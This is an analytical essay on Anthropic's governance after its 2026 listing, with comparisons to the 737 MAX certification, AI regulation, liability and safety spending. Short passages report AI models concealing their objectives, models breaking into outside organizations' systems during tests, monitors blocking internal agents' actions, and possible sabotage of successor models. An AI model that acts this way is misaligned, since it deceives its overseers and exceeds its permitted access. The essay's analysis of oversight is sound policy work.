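This structure blocks one way a listed company can lose its principles. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales imagined a bidder who offers to buy a clean company at a high price and make it dirty but more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision won't affect the outcome, so he sells even if he would prefer the company to stay clean. Managers who expect such a bid make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes.

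### The argument over mission guardians

Fried and Reiter doubt that people like Anthropic's trustees can protect a mission by overriding investors. They argue that such guardians can cost investors a great deal of money and bring about the opposite of what the guardians want. They use Ben & Jerry's as their precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli distributor, and boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever overrode the directors the next year and gave the distributor permanent rights, and later spun off its ice-cream business.

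Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made the same mistake in 2023. They dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him to run the company safely, but he ended up back in charge and the most safety-minded directors left. Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, when he and Reiter analysed it, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects trustees who know this to push for safety but back down before investors lose patience, though he accepts that the arrangement is untested.

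AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI developers, had earlier treated the same power as a defect. It argued that if shareholders can abolish the trust, Anthropic has not shown that the trust can do anything they dislike. The two views agree about the facts, but Fried wants an arrangement that investors will tolerate for decades, whereas AI Lab Watch wants one that works in the rare case when safety and profit conflict badly. That rare case seems the better test for a company that warns of catastrophes.

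The listing has also changed who can discipline the trustees. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can now overrule them, rather than outside investors. Fried's reason for confidence in Anthropic therefore applies only to the extent that the founders and employees think like investors.

The evidence about guardians is also thin, because it comes from only three companies. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the Israeli decision, but its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer-health business also hurt them during that period. Nobody knows what OpenAI would be like if its directors had kept quiet. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also mentions a larger group of related companies, European firms that foundations own or control. Research suggests that these firms have been fairly profitable, and some scholars think foundations help them resist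 short-term pressure. But the foundations usually own valuable shares in their companies, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

### SpaceX's listing and OpenAI's delay

SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. Elon Musk controls it through shares that carry extra votes. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and no colleague can outvote him. But because he owns a large part of SpaceX, a fall in the share price costs him far more than it would cost someone whose power came only from a share like Anthropic's Class F.

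SpaceX's shareholders may also find it harder to sue than Boeing's did. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for anyone suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's valuation in June, a 3 per cent stake would have been worth about $52 billion.

OpenAI was expecting to list at around the same time as Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said OpenAI would probably have published its accounts by the time Anthropic set a price. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (2026), so private investors can keep negotiating terms with it, as SoftBank did. Public investors could also change how OpenAI is run before it lists. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevents it from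 listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement.

### What happens to firms that go public

Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared American firms that went public with firms that filed to do so but withdrew. Because the two groups might have differed from the start, he used swings in the Nasdaq stock index during the two months after each filing. A firm that files just before the market falls is more likely to withdraw, and the fall has little to do with the quality of that firm's research.

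Going public didn't change how many patents a firm produced, but the quality of its own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent. Skilled inventors left, and the work of those who stayed got worse. The firms partly made up for this by hiring people and buying inventions. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board. Such executives are harder to remove, which suggests that market pressure was partly responsible for the decline.

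These results concern firms whose decision to list depended on market conditions. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, so it may be a different kind of firm. Its founders are also harder to remove than almost any chief executive in Bernstein's sample. Even so, exploratory safety research could suffer as the exploratory work he studied did, because it takes years and the researchers doing it can earn more elsewhere. The firms he studied also lost skilled inventors, which seems relevant to Anthropic because its listing has made many of its staff rich.

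*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compares listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts.

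Most of the private firms in their data were small, closely held businesses, which have little in common with a company that raised billions from outside investors before it listed. Naomi Feldman and colleagues later used American tax returns and found instead that listed firms invested more than private ones, especially in research. Anthropic and SpaceX have not stopped investing since they listed. If short-term pressure affects them, its effects should appear in work that investors can't easily observe, while spending on data centres continues to grow.

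### When insiders can sell

Anthropic's founders and largest shareholders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Other insiders can sell in stages, under agreements called lock-ups. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report, gives the maximum number of shares that each stage releases.

| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
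| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or by 17 May | about 3.0 billion |

The release after the 2026 results could cover 1.7 billion shares, more than the 980 million Anthropic sold to the public. At the price on 1 December, they would be worth about $188 billion. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares when trading began and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most employees must then use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date well in advance.

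The first results will therefore affect the price at which thousands of employees can sell shares that make up a large part of their wealth. In Stein's terms, managers who want to please their staff will put more weight on the current share price (a higher π) in the months before those results. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met their earnings forecasts, so these months deserve attention. The fixed trading plans should reduce the pressure later, because an employee who chose a sale date two months ago can't react to this week's news.

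Earlier shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, so few would lose money if the price halved from $110 to $55. But people who have seen their shares reach $110 may well regard that fall as a loss.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Investors paid the offer price of $83 for Anthropic shares on 18 November. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, briefly passed $115 and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the offer price. A day later they fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to $82.79, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). They then gained about a third in a week, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026).

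Nobody has established a single cause for the fall. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists a wider slump in technology shares, doubts about spending on AI, the high valuation and the shares that insiders may soon sell. On the day of the low, the Nasdaq-100 index was down by nearly 5 per cent at one point. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reports that SpaceX's shares had also fallen below their offer price about a month after its listing.

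Stock analysts have been far more optimistic about Anthropic than its first-week share price implied. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* counts 13 analysts, 12 of whom recommend buying the shares, and finanzen.at's *Yikes! Anthropic Stock Is Down 28%* (2026) gives a median price target of $137.50 among 15 analysts. Oppenheimer forecasts 2028 revenue of $275.1 billion and an operating margin above 20 per cent. Few analysts seem to be asking Anthropic to slow down or spend less, and their targets set high expectations for its managers.

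Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. MarketBeat listed this as neutral news on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares were trading at almost $99, up from $91.88 at the previous close. Other AI shares were also recovering, and funds were expected to buy Anthropic because it was about to join major indexes. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it counts against the idea that they punish every delay.

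Managers can also learn very little about what investors think of a particular safety decision from a share price that changes by a third in a week. If an unpopular precaution took 3 per cent off the price, nobody could distinguish the fall from an ordinary bad day. Managers may guess what investors want, and they could overestimate or underestimate how cautious investors are.

### Which powers matter after a listing

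Meta in 2022 is the best evidence of how a falling share price can influence a company when shareholders can't win a vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, while advertising revenue weakened and he spent heavily on virtual reality. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend much less on virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta dismissed 11,000 people, and it announced another 10,000 job cuts the following March.

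Zuckerberg might have cut jobs anyway, because sales were falling. He also kept spending on virtual reality, and the division's losses grew in 2023. A founder with control can apparently protect the project he cares about most while making concessions on others. The same power could protect safety work during a slump if Anthropic's founders care most about safety, but safety might be among the things cut at a company whose founder cares most about winning.

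A listing therefore gives the share price more influence over a company. Investors in a private company see a new price only when somebody buys shares, perhaps a few times a year, whereas Anthropic's employees can now check the value of their shares every minute. Founder control doesn't remove this pressure, since Anthropic still pays its staff in shares and may one day need to sell more shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic warned investors that insider sales, or even the expectation of them, could make it harder to raise money.

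Smaller shareholders also gain a right to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation challenge how its directors balance profit and mission, but only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. Now $2 million worth is enough, or about 18,000 shares. A shareholder could use this right to demand more safety or more profit, though courts rarely second-guess directors who decide carefully and have no conflict of interest. Anthropic has warned buyers that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, which would make it harder for them to complain about too much caution.

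After the listing, investors' threat to refuse new money is weaker, at least for a while. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it, and it can spend that whether or not investors later approve. Funds that track the Russell 1000 will also have to buy its shares, whatever the price, when the index adds Anthropic on 11 December. The threat will grow stronger again if Anthropic's computing bills outgrow its cash.

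After a listing, fewer parties can set conditions by contract. SoftBank attached conditions to its investment in OpenAI, which someone buying shares on Nasdaq can't do, but lenders and suppliers still can. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares on ordinary matters, but they rent Anthropic much of its computing power. Their cloud marketplaces and Microsoft's brought in about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic than anyone who bought shares in November.

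Founder control mainly affects shareholders' votes, which Boeing's shareholders hardly used before the crashes. Boeing's executives already wanted much of what shareholders wanted, and their pay encouraged this. Whether the same happens at Anthropic depends less on the 49.9 per cent than on what the seven founders and their employees want when caution starts to cost them money. Shareholders who want the company to be more careful can't outvote the founders either.

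## Certification of aircraft and the outside checks on AI models

The FAA is a certifying regulator, a public authority that must approve a product before anyone may legally use it. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such approval for general-purpose AI models. But governments do test models and demand reports, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

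### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will prove that the aircraft meets each. Years of tests and calculations follow, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a separate group of FAA specialists decides how much training airline pilots will need. For a new version of an old aircraft, the manufacturer can amend the existing certificate, and many of the parts it hasn't changed need only meet older rules. Boeing did this with the MAX, and the process still took about five years.

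How reliable an aircraft system must be depends on what happens when it fails. A "catastrophic" failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which mainly gives the crew more work, is allowed once in 100,000 hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, these limits allow one catastrophic failure in more than 300 years and 30 major failures every year.

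Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. The rules therefore allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. If Boeing had taken its 2012 simulator test seriously, it would have had to rate the failure as catastrophic and redesign the system.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly 90% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. Congress passed a law to encourage even more delegation, and it took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

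Delegation had an advantage because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. But Boeing also paid them and set their deadlines. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39 per cent of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt potentially undue pressure.

MCAS did not get a full review because different officials saw different parts of it. FAA engineers looked at the early, weaker version and then left the safety assessment to Boeing. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it didn't send documents describing the change to the FAA. Some FAA test pilots knew about the stronger version from flying it, but the inspector general found that the certification engineers and training specialists did not. A panel of regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system.

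### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020, and its rules closely match the failures of the MAX. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and it can fine managers who interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on an unusual feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

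Another part of the Act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after December 2022, soon came under commercial pressure. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX that lacked such a system, and it warned that it might cancel the larger one. Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. A panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's authorized employees were better protected than before, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

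### The power to ground a fleet

The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved, immediately and without going to court first. It grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after the door plug blew off in January 2024.

The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, reasoning that a warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

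After the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing found it hard to hurry the agency. The company hoped to have the plane flying again by the end of 2019, but that December the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that this was unrealistic. Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg shortly afterward. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than the $244 million fine in its 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors.

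### What the rules for AI models require

The European Union's AI Act is the closest AI equivalent to an aviation regulator's power to ground aircraft. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe, but the Act does not require any of these steps before a model is released.

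Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue, which is far below current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The largest fine the Commission could impose on it in 2026 is about $138 million, less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter. Losing access to European customers would be a far more serious threat.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report on a new model's abilities and safety tests before releasing it, and send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence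 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed, so California first requires companies to produce evidence about the risks. The report accepts that the state still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. (Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.)

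New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a real, though vague, limit. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to change it (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, 2026). The amended law relies on disclosure instead, with incident reports due within 72 hours.

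Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance, starting in 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some protection from injury lawsuits.

| Rule | Starting date | Can it block a release? |
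|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | None (a bill) | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | No |
| Federal pre-release testing | Ordered in June 2026 | Not formally |
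| White House accord | September 2026 | No |

Congress could replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would put frontier safety under federal law and require companies to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, one of the act's sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Tam wrote in November that none of the federal proposals had become law, including some that would require evaluation before release or a way to shut down dangerous systems.

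The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what the new majority would do, and some incoming committee leaders were already trying to protect their jurisdiction by lobbying against a special panel on AI.

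### Federal tests before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests how useful models are for hacking and for making biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it models before release. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the centre has no permanent basis in law. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models by agreement with companies, and it can't stop a company from releasing one.

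President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials on 2 June to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only in biology, or that deceived its developers, could therefore fall outside the scheme. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

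CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a bolder version: approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House objected.

The government finished the scheme in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government had no plans to do so. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the scheme covered. Critics can at least compare Boeing's aircraft with the FAA's public standards, but nobody outside the scheme can make that comparison for an AI model.

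### The two models that Washington took offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cited national security and told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

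This order resembled the grounding of an airliner in its speed and effect, but its legal basis was different. The department used its control over exports, which under American rules include giving a foreigner access to restricted technology inside the United States. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans, and Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. If developers adopt them, the next order of this kind may not take a model offline in the United States.

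Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the government had asked it to. It got permission for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. (The think tank is a long-standing critic of Trump, and Conner, who makes the same argument elsewhere, is its vice president for technology policy.)

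The opposing legal view is that the president can't create a licensing system on his own. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop one that had no plausible basis in a statute. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had made a similar point in May. Both sides could be right, since a company may comply with an unlawful request rather than spend a year in court while its newest model is offline. The government can evidently stop a release when it wants to, but AI developers have no regulator that must review every powerful model, apply a known standard and give reasons.

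In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### Evaluators inside the company

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on AI companies to arrange their own checks. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Each company promised to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called this self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed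 auditor or common testing method. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed third-party evaluators in their companies, a more ambitious check than a periodic audit. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see how a company's leaders weigh a warning against a launch date, whereas CAISI's testers mostly see the finished model.

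Boeing's authorized employees acted for an outside authority but depended on Boeing for promotion. Embedded evaluators would come from outside the AI developer and wouldn't depend on it for promotion. But no public authority stands behind them, so they may have nobody to report to if the developer ignores their advice. They will also depend on the developer for access, and perhaps for payment. Enron's auditor was formally independent too, and it still failed to stop the company's accounting fraud. Embedded evaluators would be a much stronger check if their contract let them publish their findings without the developer's consent.

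Evaluators with no ties to the developers may also be hard to find, because few people understand these models and most who do have worked for a developer. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI and was forced out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his links to Anthropic. Ball has since moved in the opposite direction and joined OpenAI.

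### Two opposite conclusions from the FAA's record

One conclusion from the 737 MAX is that AI developers need a certifying regulator. Boeing was under pressure from Airbus but still had to satisfy the FAA before it could deliver an aircraft. An AI developer under similar pressure can release a model as soon as its own managers agree, and no official is required to catch their mistakes. The FAA's refusal to be rushed in 2019 shows that an attentive regulator can resist pressure even from a company as important as Boeing.

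The other conclusion is that certification made the MAX worse. An amended certificate was quicker to get than a new one, which gave Boeing a reason to modify a 1960s design instead of starting afresh. Boeing also played down MCAS to avoid extra certification work and simulator training. Approval may have reassured airlines that would otherwise have asked more questions.

AI rules can create the same temptation. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a large change small. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives a developer a reason to train a model with slightly fewer. The federal scheme depends on how well a model hacks in a classified test, so a developer might prefer a version that does badly.

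These are faults in how regulators decide what to examine, and abolishing the regulator wouldn't fix them. Southwest would have wanted to avoid simulator training even without an FAA, because the training costs money. If nobody had required training, Boeing wouldn't have needed to hide MCAS from officials, but it could also have told no one about it. A better fix is to base the amount of scrutiny on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it, as Congress tried to do in 2020.

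The MAX is also a poor guide to how well certification usually works, because people remember it as a failure. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025. Certification was only one reason for this, along with pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation. Still, the MAX was an exception in a very safe system, and AI has no comparable system.

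Copying that system would be difficult. The FAA can demand that a failure happen less than once in a billion hours because engineers know how to estimate such rates for valves and wires, but nobody can yet estimate them for an AI model's choices. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure how well models are aligned may decline because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. A regulator would have to rely on tests that the developer doesn't fully trust. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that companies would capture a regulator that approved models, or politicians would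 use it against their enemies. The MAX case supports the first concern, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the second hard to dismiss.

The length of a review would also be a problem. Models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and a review as long as the 737 MAX's would last longer than several generations of models. Thirty days is more realistic, but a model would still lose about a sixth of its first six months on sale.

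### Paying for the damage

Without a certifier, the threat of lawsuits could still make a developer careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified a limit to this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company deciding how much to spend on care, x, wants to make the following as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at care level x, h is the harm an accident would do, and y is the value of everything the company owns. The company can't pay more than y, so it ignores any harm above that amount.

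Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent by delaying a model, at a cost of $1 billion. The delay would prevent an average of $5 billion in harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. But if the company must pay for any disaster it causes and owns only $700 billion, the delay saves it an average of just $700 million. That is less than the delay costs, so the company releases the model at once.

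The result changes if the company has to pay only when it has been careless, and a court would consider skipping the delay careless. Delaying then removes all its liability, which saves it 0.2 per cent of $700 billion, or $1.4 billion, so it waits. In this example, a company needs $1 trillion in assets before it will choose the delay if it must always pay, but $500 billion if it pays only for carelessness. Shavell showed that, in general, a rule based on carelessness keeps companies careful at lower levels of wealth. The rule works only if a court knows what a careful developer would have done. The frameworks that California makes developers publish could help, because they record what each company considered adequate before anything went wrong.

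A high valuation gives shareholders a reason to favour safety. Anthropic's shareholders would lose about $2 trillion if a disaster destroyed the company, so on these numbers they would want the delay under either rule. They would still ignore any harm beyond $2 trillion, and Anthropic says its technology could endanger humanity. They would also become less cautious as the share price fell. If growth stalled and the company was struggling to survive, they would have little left to lose and might accept a risk they would refuse today. Victims of a disaster would also have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors, including the suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

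In a 1984 article, Shavell compared liability with regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do, and it costs little to run while nothing goes wrong. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. These considerations all apply strongly to frontier AI, except perhaps the running costs, so the comparison suggests using both liability and regulation.

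### Insurers and customers

Insurers can act as private regulators because they inspect what they insure and charge careless companies more. This works only if they are willing to sell the cover, since otherwise they have no reason to ask for a company's test results. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Shavell's argument also implies that a company has little reason to buy cover for losses that it could never pay.

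The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor owners to carry as much insurance as the market will provide. Since the 1970s they have also had to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident at any plant, and the law limits their total liability. In effect each owner insures the others, and so has a reason to care how they behave. But nuclear plants also need a licence to operate, so the pool supplements a certifying regulator.

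Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Competitors therefore bear part of the harm from a careless developer's accidents, which weakens that developer's reason to be careful and gives careful developers a selfish reason to want rules for everyone. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both support transparency and outside audits.

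Customers are a weak substitute for a regulator when a product harms other people, because they protect themselves first. Airlines knew far more about aircraft than most businesses know about AI models, and Southwest could bargain over simulator training. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to complain if the model gives wrong answers or leaks data, but much less reason to care whether it helps a stranger build a weapon. Tam advises companies to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties, and to make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. That would help contain an accident on their own premises.

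### Accidents that nobody has to see

An airliner crash can't be hidden. Operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and of certain dangerous incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a flight control failure. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and investigators with no commercial interest in the outcome publish what they find. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency instruction to every American airline that flew the MAX. The instruction didn't mention MCAS, so even this reporting and investigation didn't prevent the second crash. But because of it, investigators knew what to look for in March 2019 and could connect the two crashes within days.

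An AI developer is often the first to know about a failure, and sometimes the only one. The victims may never have used its products. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests going back to April. If a criminal uses an AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's network, the hospital may discover the break-in but never learn which model helped. A flaw can also pass unnoticed from one model to the next, now that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do part of its research.

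The two 737 MAX crashes were so visible that Boeing couldn't avoid paying for them, through a grounded fleet, cancelled orders and lawsuits. If an AI developer's failures stay hidden, its share price won't fall, nobody will sue, and no regulator will know to step in.

Reporting rules are beginning to fill this gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the law's definition of such an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers. A model that broke into a company's computers and caused $10 million in damage, without hurting or deceiving anyone, might not qualify. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary with the companies'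 names removed.

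## How much AI developers spend on safety, and what delay costs them

Safety research at Anthropic competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to a draft of the company's registration statement described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also told prospective investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear, but it didn't disclose how much it spends on that work. The partial figures that are public suggest that safety is a small share of total costs. If that is right, a manager under pressure has less to gain from cutting the safety budget than from finishing safety tests early or giving them fewer chips.

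### What counts as safety

A developer might test whether its coding model deletes files that the user wanted to keep. A model that does this is both unsafe and a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales would run much the same test. An accountant could charge the test to safety, to product development, or half to each. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, made a similar connection in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, saying that investors' more immediate worry about misbehaving models is whether the companies can keep scaling up.

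Monitoring is also hard to count purely as safety spending, because it might catch an AI sabotaging its successor or an ordinary mistake that would have wasted a day's work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

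The share also depends on what we divide by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of how a developer might report its use of computing power. Research to make models more capable takes 64 per cent, serving customers takes 19, safety and similar research takes 4, and classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) take another 4. Safety research is then 4 per cent of all computing but 6 per cent of the computing used for research. Adding the classifiers brings safety to 8 per cent of the total. Shares of staff or money would differ again, because someone who studies a model's inner workings may earn a high salary but use few chips, whereas a classifier needs many chips and hardly any staff.

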